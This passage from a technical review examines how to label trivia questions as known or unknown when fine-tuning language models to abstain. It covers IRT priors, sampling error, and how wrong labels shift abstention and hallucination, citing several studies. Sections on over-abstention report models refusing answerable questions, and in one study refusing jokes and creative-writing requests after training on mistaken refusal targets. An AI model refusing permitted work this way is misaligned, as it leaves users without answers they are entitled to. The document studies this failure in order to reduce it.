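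This reordering can correct real mistakes, most obviously lucky guesses. Under the one-in-ten rule, a single success makes a question "known" however obscure it is. With κ = 10, one success in ten on a question with a predicted rate of 0.01 gives an estimate of 0.055, which is below the cutoff of 0.1. The same result on a question with a predicted rate of 0.5 gives 0.30. The difference makes sense because a lone correct answer is more likely to be luck if hardly any comparable model knows the fact.

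The prediction for a question must not use the model's own answers to that question, or the same evidence counts twice. Leaving the model out of the panel and estimating its θ from other questions avoids this.

### A fact that only one model knows

The estimate of 0.45 after five correct answers out of five is concerning, because a developer with a cutoff of 0.5 would label the question "unknown" and train the model to say it doesn't know the answer. The model would need seven correct answers in a row to pass that cutoff, and 72 to pass a cutoff of 0.9.

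The main objection to IRT labels is that a single ability score pulls every estimate towards what similar models know, so the labels can miss a fact that this model learned and the others did not. This is most likely to happen with obscure facts in one developer's training data, which are exactly the facts a model-specific label should capture.

The same pull can hide an unusual gap in a model's knowledge. One example is the model that answers "Seattle" every time when asked for the capital of Washington state. If the question is easy, with *b* = −2, the predicted success rate is 0.99, and the estimate is still 0.66 after five wrong answers out of five. The question would count as known, but a pipeline that uses the model's own correct reply as the training target would have none to use.

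The extreme case is a developer who takes no samples of a question and relies on the prediction alone. In the two-parameter model, the prediction reaches the cutoff τ when

$$b_j \le \theta - \frac{1}{a_j}\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

At τ = 0.5 this reduces to *b* ≤ θ, so the model "knows" the answer to every question up to difficulty θ and to no harder ones. Any two models with the same ability would get identical labels, and training on these labels could teach a model only which questions are generally hard.

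The strength of the objection depends on how much models of equal ability differ. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked at 1,348 language models on 5,761 reasoning questions from BIG-Bench Hard. Two of the models had almost the same total, 3,253 and 3,239 correct, but on 2,158 questions exactly one of them was right. Some of that disagreement is luck, so the number is weaker evidence for the objection than it seems.

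Their results on a set of logic puzzles are harder to explain by luck. One model correctly answered all 122 puzzles whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No". Another did the opposite. Because their totals are nearly equal, a single ability score would give both models about a 50% chance on a typical puzzle, which would be badly wrong every time. This pattern looks like a habit of giving one answer rather than a difference in knowledge, and open trivia questions don't have a "Yes" or "No" answer to favour.

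Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models so close in ability that a 40-item test could not distinguish them on any of the eight benchmarks. These pairs still differed on a median of 1,052 items out of about 5,000. Some of this difference is noise, since a model's results also change when it is retested, on about 3% of items in one benchmark and 25% in another.

Similar models differ in which trivia facts they know, and these differences are common enough to matter. The best direct evidence is still Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two similar models, each of which correctly answered hundreds of TriviaQA questions that the other got wrong, though chance may account for some of these cases.

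### How much weight the prediction deserves

The simplest reply to the objection is to trust the prediction less. A weight of ten trials was an arbitrary choice, and the data can suggest a better one. Suppose a Beta prior shared by the whole dataset has the weight κ<sub>0</sub> = α + β, and the IRT predictions explain a share *R*² of the variance in *p* between questions. If the predictions are right on average and the remaining scatter around them also follows a Beta distribution with a constant weight, the variances balance when

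$$\kappa = \frac{\kappa_0}{1-R^2}$$

For the lopsided distribution that reproduces the figures from *Inside-Out*, κ<sub>0</sub> is about 0.5. The next table shows how well IRT would have to predict *p* in such a dataset to justify each weight, and how each weight changes the running example.

| Weight κ | Variance that predictions must explain | Estimate after 0 of 5 | Estimate after 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
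| 10 | 95% | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | Almost none | 0.02 | 0.93 |

A weight of ten would therefore require extremely good predictions, because most trivia questions have a *p* near 0 or 1. A prediction of 0.18 then usually means that the model knows about 18% of such questions, and only rarely that it answers each one correctly 18% of the time. In the first case, a few correct samples should be almost enough to establish that the model knows the answer. With a suitably low weight, the estimate still reflects that the model knows the unusual fact, but the prior also corrects lucky guesses much less.

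Nobody has published an *R*² for trivia labels. A developer could estimate it by sampling 100 answers to each of a few hundred questions and comparing the results with the predictions.

Another reply adds a residual to the formula, a term δ<sub>*ij*</sub> for how far this model departs from its expected performance on this question:

$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = a_j(\theta_i-b_j) + \delta_{ij}$$

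If the model in the example really answers correctly 95% of the time, δ is 4.4. A value that large would be nearly impossible if residuals had a standard deviation of 1, but unremarkable if the standard deviation were 3. The standard deviation plays much the same role as κ, and the developer has to estimate it from data too.

Luo and colleagues use a more structured residual. Their method places every model and question on a map and replaces δ with the distance between them:

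$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \theta_i + \beta_j - \lVert z_i - w_j\rVert$$

Here β is the easiness of the question, and *z* and *w* are the positions of the model and the question. A model does better on questions that lie near it. In a test with 100 models, the researchers hid some of the results and predicted them. Predictions based only on each model's record on every combination of task and correct answer had a log loss, a measure of prediction error, of 0.3538. Adding the map reduced it to 0.3320, which raised the typical probability assigned to the actual result from 70% to 72%.

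The map can only use patterns that several models or questions share. If a fact appeared in just one model's training data, the rest of the table contains no information about it, and only that model's own samples can show whether the model knows it.

### Separate abilities for separate topics

A model may be good at chemistry and mediocre at everything else. Suppose its ability is 1 overall but 2.5 in chemistry. If the question in the running example is about chemistry, using the chemistry ability raises the prediction from 0.18 to 0.68. Five correct answers then give an estimate of 0.79, even when the prediction has a weight of ten.

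Takayama and Shimizu tested how well a single ability explains performance within individual MMLU subjects, using results for more than 6,500 model entries from two public leaderboards. They measured how much of the variation in results came from a single component, a pattern shared across the subject's questions. The table gives the three subjects with the highest average discrimination and the three with the lowest. Their formula multiplies *a* by 1.702, so their discriminations are not on the same scale as those above.

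| Subject | Share of the largest component (%) | Average discrimination | Questions with zero discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school psychology | 63.7 | 1.87 | 62 of 545 |
| High school government and politics | 62.7 | 1.93 | 5 of 193 |
| Miscellaneous | 60.5 | 1.88 | 97 of 783 |
| College mathematics | 27.6 | 0.24 | 58 of 100 |
| Abstract algebra | 25.7 | 0.17 | 46 of 100 |
| High school mathematics | 21.0 | 0.16 | 121 of 270 |

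Estimating one ability per subject works tolerably for the three subjects at the top but badly for mathematics. On 121 of the 270 high school mathematics questions, a model's fitted ability was unrelated to its chance of answering correctly. Many of the models may have been guessing, since these questions were very hard for the panel.

Even the 64% for psychology is weaker evidence of a single ability than it seems, because most of the data were probabilities that models gave to the correct option. Takayama and Shimizu show that such data make a single component look stronger. When they simulated models that differed in just one ability, the component's share was 100% for probabilities and 49% for right-or-wrong answers. The simulated probabilities contained no noise, so the share for real ones would be below 100% even if models differed in just one ability. But a gap of 36 points is large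 enough that it could also reflect a lot of knowledge that a subject score doesn't capture.

Studies disagree on whether to fit several abilities at once. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variance in abilities across their eight benchmarks and three factors explained 77%. They also found that truthfulness was almost unrelated to how strictly a model refuses harmful requests. Hofmann and colleagues, using 102 models and six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, got better results from fitting one ability per benchmark than from fitting several abilities at once or a single ability for all six. Fitting several abilities takes more data, and even a score for a very narrow topic can't identify a single fact that a model knows by accident.

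### More samples where prediction and data disagree

The last reply is to draw more answers when a result is surprising under the prior. In the running example, if the prior has a weight of ten, the probability of getting five correct answers out of five is about 0.002. A pipeline could draw 25 more answers whenever the result had a probability below, say, 0.01. If this happened for 5% of the questions, the average number of samples per question would rise only from 5 to 6.25.

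More samples won't help enough if the prior keeps its full weight. Thirty correct answers out of thirty would still give an estimate of only 0.80, below a cutoff of 0.9. The pipeline should also lower the prior's weight once the data contradict the prediction, and with κ = 0.5 the estimate becomes 0.99. The pipeline then uses IRT to decide where to sample, which is safer than letting the prior outweigh the samples. It still misses facts that the model recalls only occasionally, because five failures on a hard question match the prediction and so don't lead to more sampling.

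### Where IRT has worked, and where it missed something

The strongest results for IRT concern the ranking of whole models. Hofmann and colleagues estimated a model's ability from a few questions and always asked next the question with the highest Fisher information, which for the two-parameter model is

$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,P_j(1-P_j)$$

The method favours questions that separate models sharply and that the model has about an even chance of answering correctly. The researchers tested it on training checkpoints from six models. They used each checkpoint's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. With ten questions, the predicted rank was off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 14.1 for IRT scoring of random questions and 20.0 for plain accuracy on random questions. With 500 questions, the method beat plain accuracy by less than one place.

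So a developer can estimate θ with few resources, but this doesn't show that the predicted *p* for any single question is accurate. Hofmann and colleagues also note that the fit gives the same maximum difficulty to every question that no model in the panel answers correctly. A question about a fact that only the newest model knows would be in that group.

The same study also found that many questions with low discrimination had wrong gold answers, a finding that may be more useful for labels. Sets of 100 MMLU questions selected with the method contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 in random sets of 100. If strong models do no better than weak ones on a question, somebody should check its gold answer before any model trains on it. Discarding all such questions automatically would go too far, because questions about facts that models know or lack by accident also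 have low discrimination.

Takayama and Shimizu's framework addresses the shortage of data by using the probability a model gives to the correct option alongside ordinary right-or-wrong results. The fit treats each probability as a fraction of a correct answer. In their simulations, which started with right-or-wrong results from 100 models, adding probabilities from 50 more models improved the estimates of the question parameters slightly more than adding right-or-wrong results from 100 more. But open trivia answers run to several tokens and have many acceptable wordings, so no single probability gives *p*. There is also no direct probability to use when a model reasons before answering.

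The two kinds of data also have to measure the same thing. For 22 models on both leaderboards, ability estimates tended to be higher when they came from right-or-wrong results under greedy decoding than when they came from option probabilities. Much of the gap disappeared when an answer counted as correct if the right option was the most probable one. A developer who estimated ability and difficulty from greedy results would therefore be predicting greedy answers, not the random samples behind the label.

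The clearest warning comes from education. In *Knowing When to Defer*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to predict whether pupils would answer maths questions correctly, and passed the 20% least certain predictions to a teacher. They compared two ways of choosing these predictions. One used a two-parameter IRT model, which estimated each pupil's ability from 30 earlier answers and marked a prediction as uncertain when the success rate was near 0.5. The other ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measured how much its predictions varied.

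Removing the predictions that were uncertain according to the IRT model raised the AUROC on the remaining ones by 0.41 to 0.46 percentage points. Removing predictions based on the network's own uncertainty raised it by 2.0 to 2.4 points, about five times as much. Difficulty, ability, IRT uncertainty and the topics a pupil had already covered explained less than 4% of the variation in the network's uncertainty in a linear analysis, and at most 23% in a more flexible one. The larger gain shows that some of the unexplained variation is useful, though not necessarily all of it.

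Children answered the questions in this study, and the uncertainty was that of a network predicting their answers. A language model answering for itself could behave differently. Still, the study shows that ability and difficulty can leave out much of what determines a particular answer, even when the IRT model has fitted parameters for every question.

For many developers, the choice may depend on how much sampling a panel requires. Instead of collecting one answer per question from each of 100 models, a developer could sample the model to be labelled 100 times per question and measure *p* directly. A panel makes sense when its results already exist, or when the developer has many models to label. With ten such models, the panel requires the equivalent of ten extra samples per question for each.

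## What wrong labels do to the trained model

Some labels will be wrong no matter how carefully a developer samples and grades, and fine-tuning trains the model on them in the same way as on the correct ones. One wrong label among thousands does little harm. The damage depends on how the errors add up and how far their effects spread to questions outside the training set.

### How errors move the point of abstention

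Take a group of training questions that look alike to the model, so that nothing in its hidden states separates the ones it knows from the ones it doesn't. Let η (eta) be the share of the group that the model truly doesn't know. Let α now stand for the chance that a truly unknown question gets a "known" label, and β for the chance that a truly known question gets an "unknown" label. (They have nothing to do with the parameters of the Beta distribution.) The share of the group whose target is "I don't know" is then

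$$q = (1-\alpha)\,\eta + \beta\,(1-\eta) = \beta + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,\eta$$

Fine-tuning pulls the model towards this share. If the model abstains on such questions with probability *s*, the average loss from the choice between abstaining and answering is

$$-q\ln s-(1-q)\ln(1-s)$$

which is lowest at *s* = *q*. The model therefore learns how often the labels mark such questions "unknown", not how often it lacks the answer.

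Suppose it abstains whenever *q* is above 0.5. Solving for η gives the point at which abstention begins:

$$\eta^* = \frac{0.5-\beta}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

| False "known" rate α | False "unknown" rate β | Model abstains once η passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.83 |

Suppose 40% of known questions are mislabeled as unknown (β = 0.4) and no unknown questions are mislabeled as known (α = 0). A group of 100 questions of which 20 are unknown then gets 52 "I don't know" targets on average. Because these are the majority, the model abstains on all 100 questions, including the 80 it could answer. With the rates reversed, it would answer every question in a group where 80 of 100 are unknown. If the two rates are equal, the errors cancel at the decision point and don't shift it.

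Rates of this size are realistic. Suppose the model grader in the Knowledge-Weighted Fine-Tuning study graded SciQ correctly, and exact match erred only by rejecting correct answers. Then exact match had a β of about 0.30, and abstention would begin at η = 0.29.

The decision point of 0.5 is a simplification. Under greedy decoding, "I don't know" only has to be more probable than the most probable single answer, not all the answers combined. A model that gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.4 and three different answers 0.2 each will abstain. The decision point is therefore lower on questions with many plausible answers, which makes false "unknown" labels more harmful there.

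### Why errors near the cutoff do less harm

The formula assigns the same risk of a wrong label to every question in a group, but sampling errors occur mostly on questions whose success probability *p* is close to the cutoff.

Suppose the hidden states reveal *p*, so that each group contains questions with the same *p*. The model then learns to abstain as often as the rule labels such questions "unknown". Under the one-in-ten rule, the probability of that label is (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>, which equals 0.5 at *p* = 0.067, so the trained model would start answering at 0.067 instead of the intended 0.1. The all-ten rule moves this threshold to 0.933, and a cutoff of 0.5 with ten samples moves it to 0.45. These shifts affect only questions for which answering and abstaining have nearly the same expected score.

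Grading errors can affect any question, including those the model always answers correctly, where needless abstention does the most harm. A 5% error rate from a bad grader can therefore do far more harm than the same rate from too few samples.

This argument assumes that the model can tell *p* = 0.2 from *p* = 0.8. If it can't, errors near the cutoff also change what it learns about clearer questions. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Purging the Gray Zone* that label noise near the boundary is a main cause of both over-abstention and hallucination. They trained a probe on hidden states from 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict which ones the model would answer correctly. The probe separates these questions from the rest with a flat boundary, and questions farther from the boundary are clearer cases. The researchers labelled the remaining questions with the probe and fine-tuned Qwen3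 8B on the quarter nearest the boundary, a middle quarter or the farthest quarter.

On TriviaQA, the three models scored 73.2, 74.6 and 77.6 on a measure that combines answering and abstaining well. A model trained on ordinary labels, without selecting questions by distance, scored 75.0. Questions near the boundary seem to make worse training data, but the comparison does not separate two causes. In the nearest tenth, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, so those questions were hard to tell apart and many of their labels were also wrong. The 4.4-point difference between the lowest and highest scores is modest given such poor labels.

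Distance from a probe's boundary also differs from distance from a sampling cutoff. An and colleagues come closer to using the second measure in a variant that keeps only questions the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none. Dropping the doubtful questions helped a little, as the variant scored 76.2, or 1.2 points better than ordinary labels.

### What a false "known" label teaches

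In the extreme case, a developer labels every question "known", so α = 1 and β = 0, and the formula predicts that the model will never abstain. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, trained models this way as a baseline, on the gold answers to 10,000 random TriviaQA questions. With a prompt that allowed abstention, Llama 3 8B abstained on 25.3% of test questions before training and 6.9% after. The share it answered wrongly rose from 20.8% to 38.1%, while the share it answered correctly hardly changed (53.9% before, 55.0% after), so wrong answers replaced nearly all the lost abstentions.

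Any further harm depends on which answer the model is trained to give. If a lucky guess caused the false label, the gold answer matches an answer the model sampled, so the model already gives it some probability. If the grader accepted a wrong answer, the model may never have produced the gold answer, and training on it would then teach the model a new fact. The same can happen when a developer takes labels from another model's results or from an IRT prediction without sampling the model being trained.

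Gekhman and colleagues showed in 2024 why adding new facts is a problem. They kept the training set the same size, used gold answers throughout, and varied the share of facts that the model never got right. These unknown facts did almost no harm if training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, because the model had learned few of them by then. After 50 passes through the data, the model had learned them all and the damage was large. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 95.6% on HighlyKnown test questions with early stopping and 55.8% after 50 passes.

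They also fitted a straight line to the results:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

*K* and *U* are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. Replacing a tenth of the set with learned unknown facts thus causes a loss of about 1.6 percentage points. False "known" labels from lucky guesses probably cause a smaller loss, since those answers are not entirely new to the model.

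*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* reproduced the damage in 2026 and looked for the cause. Its main experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts the model already knew reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy didn't fall like this when the unknown facts were left out of training.

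Training a model on invented places did more harm when their names resembled real ones. The researchers trained the model to assign each invented place to a country. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers. With a million invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points for the realistic names and by at most 4 for the identifiers. With 10,000, it fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points for four kinds of name, in order of increasing resemblance to real ones. A common explanation, which Yang and colleagues also suspected, is that training on unknown facts teaches a model to make things up, but then all unknown facts should be about equally harmful.

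The damage therefore seems to come mainly from interference between similar entries. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model more likely to answer "Greece" for Milan, because it represents the two names similarly. Trivia questions are about real people and places, so training on an unfamiliar gold answer is likely to interfere with facts the model has already learned.

Training on the model's own answers avoids most of this. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, fine-tuned six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on their own greedy answers, whether right or wrong. The share of wrong answers rose or fell by at most about four points. When the target is the model's own answer, a false "known" label fails to teach the model to abstain but seems to add few new errors.

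### Long answers that mix known and unknown claims

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) filters the claims inside longer replies. Its method, Recall Rewrite, shows what happens when training targets contain facts the model lacks, though it doesn't flip labels between "known" and "unknown".

They started with 3,468 prompts and human-written replies from the Open Assistant dataset. GPT-5 mini split the replies into about 64,000 claims and marked 39,853 of them as requiring knowledge. It then wrote five questions about each of these, and the base model, Qwen3 4B before any fine-tuning, answered every question twice at temperature 0.5. GPT-5 mini judged whether each answer supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. If question *j* received *e*<sub>*j*</sub> supporting and *d*<sub>*j*</sub> contradicting answers, the claim counts as known when

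$$\#\{j: e_j \ge 1\} \ge 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \#\{j: d_j \ge 1\} \le 2$$

A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions have a supporting answer and at most two have a contradicting one. By this rule, the model knew 79.4% of the claims. GPT-5 mini removed the other claims and rewrote the replies without them. It replaced 302 replies with refusals because too little remained. One reply stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The model gave 27% in all ten of its answers, which is dark matter's share of total mass and energy, so GPT-5 mini removed the claim even though it is true.

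The most informative experiment varied only the share of known claims in the targets. Every version of the training set had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. Becker and colleagues tested the models on 500 prompts from WildHalu, which asks about real-world entities of many kinds, and on 500 requests for biographies.

| Known claims in training | WildHalu: refusals | WildHalu: supported claims | WildHalu: share supported | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: share supported |
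|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97 | 5,418 | 84.7% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 45 | 5,806 | 78.7% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 22 | 4,458 | 79.0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models trained on the same number of refusals, yet refusals on biographies fell from 214 to 13 when half the claims were unknown. Unfamiliar facts in some targets can apparently undo the abstention that other targets teach. This looks like the learned guessing that the experiment with invented places gave evidence against, but that experiment measured forgotten facts and its models weren't trained to abstain, so both effects may be real.

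Replacing the remaining known claims made little further difference to the share of supported claims, so the damage here was not proportional to the number of claims replaced. The experiment did not control reply length, which also fell, from an average of 16.5 claims to 12.6. On biographies, training only on known claims, instead of on a mix where half were known, produced about 1,600 fewer supported claims and about 4,000 fewer unsupported ones. That is worthwhile if λ, here the penalty for an unsupported claim, is above about 0.4. On WildHalu the threshold is about 0.7.

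The loss of supported claims was larger when the full method was compared with training on the original replies. On WildHalu, the share of claims that were supported rose from 76.6% to 84.2%, but the number of supported claims fell from 8,059 to 6,157. That trade is worthwhile only if λ, the weight of an unsupported claim relative to a supported one, is above about 1.5. On biographies, the share rose from 36.0% to 56.2% and the number fell from 5,061 to 2,561, so the trade is worthwhile only if λ is above about 0.4.

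Much of the fall in supported claims came from refusals, most of which were reasonable. The Recall Rewrite model refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies. When the model trained on the original replies wrote those 252, fewer than 40% of its claims were true in 224 of them, and at least 70% were true in only one. On WildHalu, 8 of the 55 refusals concerned entities that the other model described mostly correctly, including the blood thinner Lovenox, about which all 21 of its claims were right. On three tests that mix answerable questions with questions about invented concepts or false premises, the Recall Rewrite model refused more of the unanswerable questions (66.3% instead of 43.9% on one test). But a smaller share of its refusals were for unanswerable questions (71.4% instead of 79.0% on the same test).

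Becker and colleagues also varied the filter, this time with 100 refusals in every training set.

| Questions that must support a claim | Contradicted questions allowed | Claims kept | WildHalu: supported claims | WildHalu: share supported | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 83.2% | 6,603 | 80.9% | 3,854 | 43.0% |
| 2 | Any number | 84.7% | 6,877 | 80.5% | 3,870 | 43.2% |
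| 2 | 2 (default) | 79.4% | 6,006 | 82.8% | 2,989 | 43.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 62.3% | 5,312 | 84.3% | 2,802 | 49.3% |
| 3, with both answers | 2 | 53.6% | 5,206 | 82.3% | 3,198 | 49.8% |

Stricter filters mostly increase reliability but leave fewer supported claims, as a higher τ does for short answers. The exception is the last row, which is worse than the default on both measures on WildHalu. A filter that discards nearly half the claims probably removes many that the model knows.

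Other methods in the comparison help isolate the effect of the training target. Training on the base model's own unchecked replies gave 73.0% supported claims on WildHalu and 34.0% on biographies, slightly worse than training on the human-written replies. When the researchers checked the model's own replies against Wikipedia and removed unsupported claims, the figures rose to 80.1% and 42.3%. A model's own reply is thus a good target mainly if somebody has checked it, as abstention pipelines do when they keep only correct samples. UNIT<sub>cut</sub>, a filter that needs less compute, removes claims to which the model gives a low probability. It reached 81.2% and 45.1% with almost no loss of supported claims, so a developer with a low λ might prefer it to Recall Rewrite.

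### How a false "unknown" label spreads

Recall Rewrite also produced some mistaken refusals. Of the 302 replies that GPT-5 mini turned into refusals, 114 had lost at most a quarter of their knowledge-dependent claims, and seven had lost none. In one prompt, the user stated that all pizzas are food and that they had eaten no food that day, then asked whether they had eaten any pizza. The original answer, "no", was correct, but the new target was a refusal for lack of information. Another refusal replaced the reply to a request for a joke.

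After training, the model refused 30 of the 541 prompts in IFEval, a test of following instructions. Most of the 30 asked for jokes, poems or other creative writing, which requires little or no factual knowledge. The model passed 13.3% of the 30, compared with 66.7% for the model trained on the original replies. On the prompts it didn't refuse, the two models did equally well. The doubtful refusals made up only about 3% of the training set, but the study did not test the effect of removing them.

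*GRAIT* gives a formula for this kind of spread. The gradient ∇*L* is the direction in which the model's parameters raise the training loss fastest. One training step of size *r* on question *x*, with "I don't know" as the target, changes the loss for the same target on another question *x*′ by about

$$\Delta L(x') \approx -r\,\langle \nabla L(x),\, \nabla L(x')\rangle$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their inner product is positive and "I don't know" becomes more probable on *x*′ too, whether or not the model knows the answer. *GRAIT* therefore gives less weight to examples that make abstention more probable nearly as much on known questions as on unknown ones.

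In 2024, Zhu and colleagues offered a similar explanation of over-abstention. They use the term "static conflict" for two questions that have similar hidden states but opposite labels. For each "unknown" question, they looked for a "known" one whose hidden state had a cosine similarity to it above 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Such pairs were common across models and datasets. Both labels can be correct, but if the model can't tell the questions apart, the "unknown" label on one acts like a false label on the other.

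The formula for *q* implies that a conflict leads the model to abstain only when "I don't know" is the target for more than half of the similar questions. That was likely in this study, because its training sets contained four "I don't know" targets for every answer.

To reduce the conflict, Zhu and colleagues kept only the "known" questions that the model answered most consistently and the "unknown" ones that it answered least consistently. On TriviaQA, this alone raised the share of correct answers from 45.4% to 49.1% for Llama 3 and from 41.3% to 45.2% for Llama 2, as their explanation predicts. But the share of wrong answers also rose, from 13.2% to 18.0% for Llama 3 and from 18.3% to 20.5% for Llama 2. On MMLU, the share of correct answers fell for both models. The gain on TriviaQA may therefore mean only that the models answered more often.

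Later work supports the general idea, and An and colleagues' results with questions near the probe's boundary fit it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces a related fault, the refusal of harmless requests, to the model representing them internally much as it represents harmful ones. Reducing that similarity during training reduced these refusals.

### Labels that expire during training

A label describes the model before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes the model. If fine-tuning enables the model to answer a question whose target is still "I don't know", a label that was correct at first becomes false. Zhu and colleagues call this dynamic conflict and consider it the other main cause of over-abstention.

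They looked for it by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B briefly on questions it already answered correctly and with confidence, then measuring all the questions again. On MMLU, the probability of the correct option rose for 69% of the 5,175 questions where it had started below 0.5. That figure counts any rise, even from 0.30 to 0.31, so it is not the share of labels that expired. On TriviaQA, the share was 12% after training on 1,000 questions and 22.5% after 8,000. Some of those rises must be regression to the mean.

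Another possible explanation for the MMLU result is that fine-tuning simply made the model's probabilities less extreme, raising the low ones and lowering the high ones without teaching it anything. The probability rose for only 13% of the questions where it started at 0.5 or above. Many of those probabilities were also close to 1 and had little room to rise.

CRaFT, a method for choosing training examples, drops "unknown" questions on which the model improved during the trial run. If expired labels cause over-abstention, dropping these questions should increase the share of correct answers. Used alone, this step reduced that share in all eight comparisons, across two models and four test sets. These results therefore give little reason to think that expired labels cause much over-abstention.

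The complete method, which also selects by consistency, scores better than ordinary labels but answers fewer questions correctly. On MMLU, Llama 3 gave 63.9% correct and 21.6% wrong answers after training on ordinary labels, and 53.3% and 9.6% after CRaFT. The researchers' score for comparing the two is

$$\text{THS} = P_c - \frac{P_{c,0}}{P_{w,0}}\,P_w$$

where *P*<sub>*c*</sub> and *P*<sub>*w*</sub> are the shares of correct and wrong answers, and the subscript 0 marks the original model. This is the λ rule with λ set to the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers, about 2 in this case. CRaFT is the better choice here only for a developer whose λ is above about 0.9. It reduces errors, but by abstaining more.

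No later study appears to have tested the dynamic explanation on its own. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses CRaFT to train models from three families, but only to study refusals.

Indirect evidence suggests that labels can become outdated in both directions, as the model gains or loses knowledge during training. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* reports an experiment with ordinary instruction data. Training only the model's attention layers, which pass information between tokens, raised accuracy on separate factual questions by about four points, while training all the layers left it nearly three points below its starting level. A developer could measure how many labels have become outdated by sampling the questions again after a short training run and counting how many cross the cutoff.

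### The missing experiment

Flipping a chosen share of reliable labels and training a model on the result would directly measure the effect of wrong labels. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment for "known" and "unknown" labels in abstention fine-tuning.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested flipped labels in a method that leaves the model unchanged and uses labelled questions to set the confidence threshold for answering, so that the error rate stays below a limit. With no flips, the system answered 84.9% of questions. Flipping 1% of the labels lowered this to 83.0%, and flipping 10% lowered it to 8.5%, because the flips raised the measured error rate and the method raised its threshold in response. Fine-tuning has no such safeguard, and random flips could make a model answer more or fewer questions,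 depending on whether α or β is larger.

In their main comparison, Asaria and colleagues trained one version of each model to abstain where its greedy answer had been wrong, and another to abstain where it had given its answer a low probability. That probability predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86, so the two sets of labels must have disagreed on many questions. When the two versions answered equally often, there was no detectable difference in their share of wrong answers for any of the six models. Disagreements that a model can't predict from the question may largely average out. But the versions trained on probabilities answered only 8% to 38% of the 700 test questions, so only a large difference would have been detectable.

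A proper test could sample 100 answers to each question and keep only the questions the model almost always or almost never answers correctly. One copy of the model would train on the clean labels, one with 20% of the "known" labels flipped, and one with 20% of the "unknown" labels flipped. If the formula is right, the copy with flipped "known" labels should start abstaining on a group of questions when about 38% of them are unknown. The copy with flipped "unknown" labels should start only when about 63% are unknown. For each flipped copy, a control with the same share of "I don't know" targets but no wrong labels would show how much of the change comes from that share alone.

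## Ways to label with less error

Shrinkage, adaptive sampling and priors from item response theory improve the estimate behind each label. Training weights based on the number of correct answers make doubtful labels count for less. Developers can also change what the model trains on by using every sampled answer without a cutoff, discarding questions with mixed results, taking labels from the model's hidden states, or grading new answers during training.

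### Training on every sampled answer

The Multisample method of Yang and colleagues draws ten answers per question and makes each one a training example, without applying a cutoff. It keeps correct answers as targets and replaces wrong ones with "I don't know". If the model is right three times in ten, the question appears in the training set ten times, three with a correct answer and seven with "I don't know".

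This teaches the model a probability of abstaining. The training loss is lowest when the model abstains as often as the targets do, so for a question with *k* correct answers out of *m* it is lowest at

$$s = 1-\frac{k}{m}$$

Because *k*/*m* equals *p* on average, chance errors cancel across questions the model treats similarly. The model therefore learns to abstain about as often as it would otherwise fail.

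Yang and colleagues compared Multisample with plain labels at τ = 0.1, using the same 8,000 questions and the same number of samples. As before, prudence is the abstention rate on questions neither the original nor the trained model got right, and over-conservativeness is the abstention rate on questions the original model got right. Besides TriviaQA, the table covers unambiguous questions that people typed into Google, taken from Natural Questions (NQ), and 1,000 easy questions that the model itself wrote.

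| Measure (%) | Cutoff of 0.1 | Multisample |
|---|---|---|
| Prudence, TriviaQA | 47.7 | 67.7 |
| Over-conservativeness, TriviaQA | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| Prudence, NQ | 31.0 | 64.7 |
| Over-conservativeness, NQ | 9.8 | 24.4 |
| Over-conservativeness, easy questions | 8.0 | 9.4 |

The gain in prudence is large, but it may not come mainly from cleaner labels. The tests used greedy decoding, which turns the learned probability back into a yes-or-no decision. "I don't know" becomes the most probable reply once its share passes about one half, so the Multisample model behaves as if its cutoff were near 0.5.

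The TriviaQA results fit this explanation. If few answers changed from right to wrong during training, Multisample produced about 5 fewer wrong answers and 2.4 fewer correct ones per 100 questions. The extra abstentions thus fell on questions that the other model got right about a third of the time, as expected if their *p* lay between 0.1 and 0.5. The trade is worthwhile if λ is above about 0.5. A comparison with plain labels at τ = 0.5 would show whether keeping all the samples helps further.

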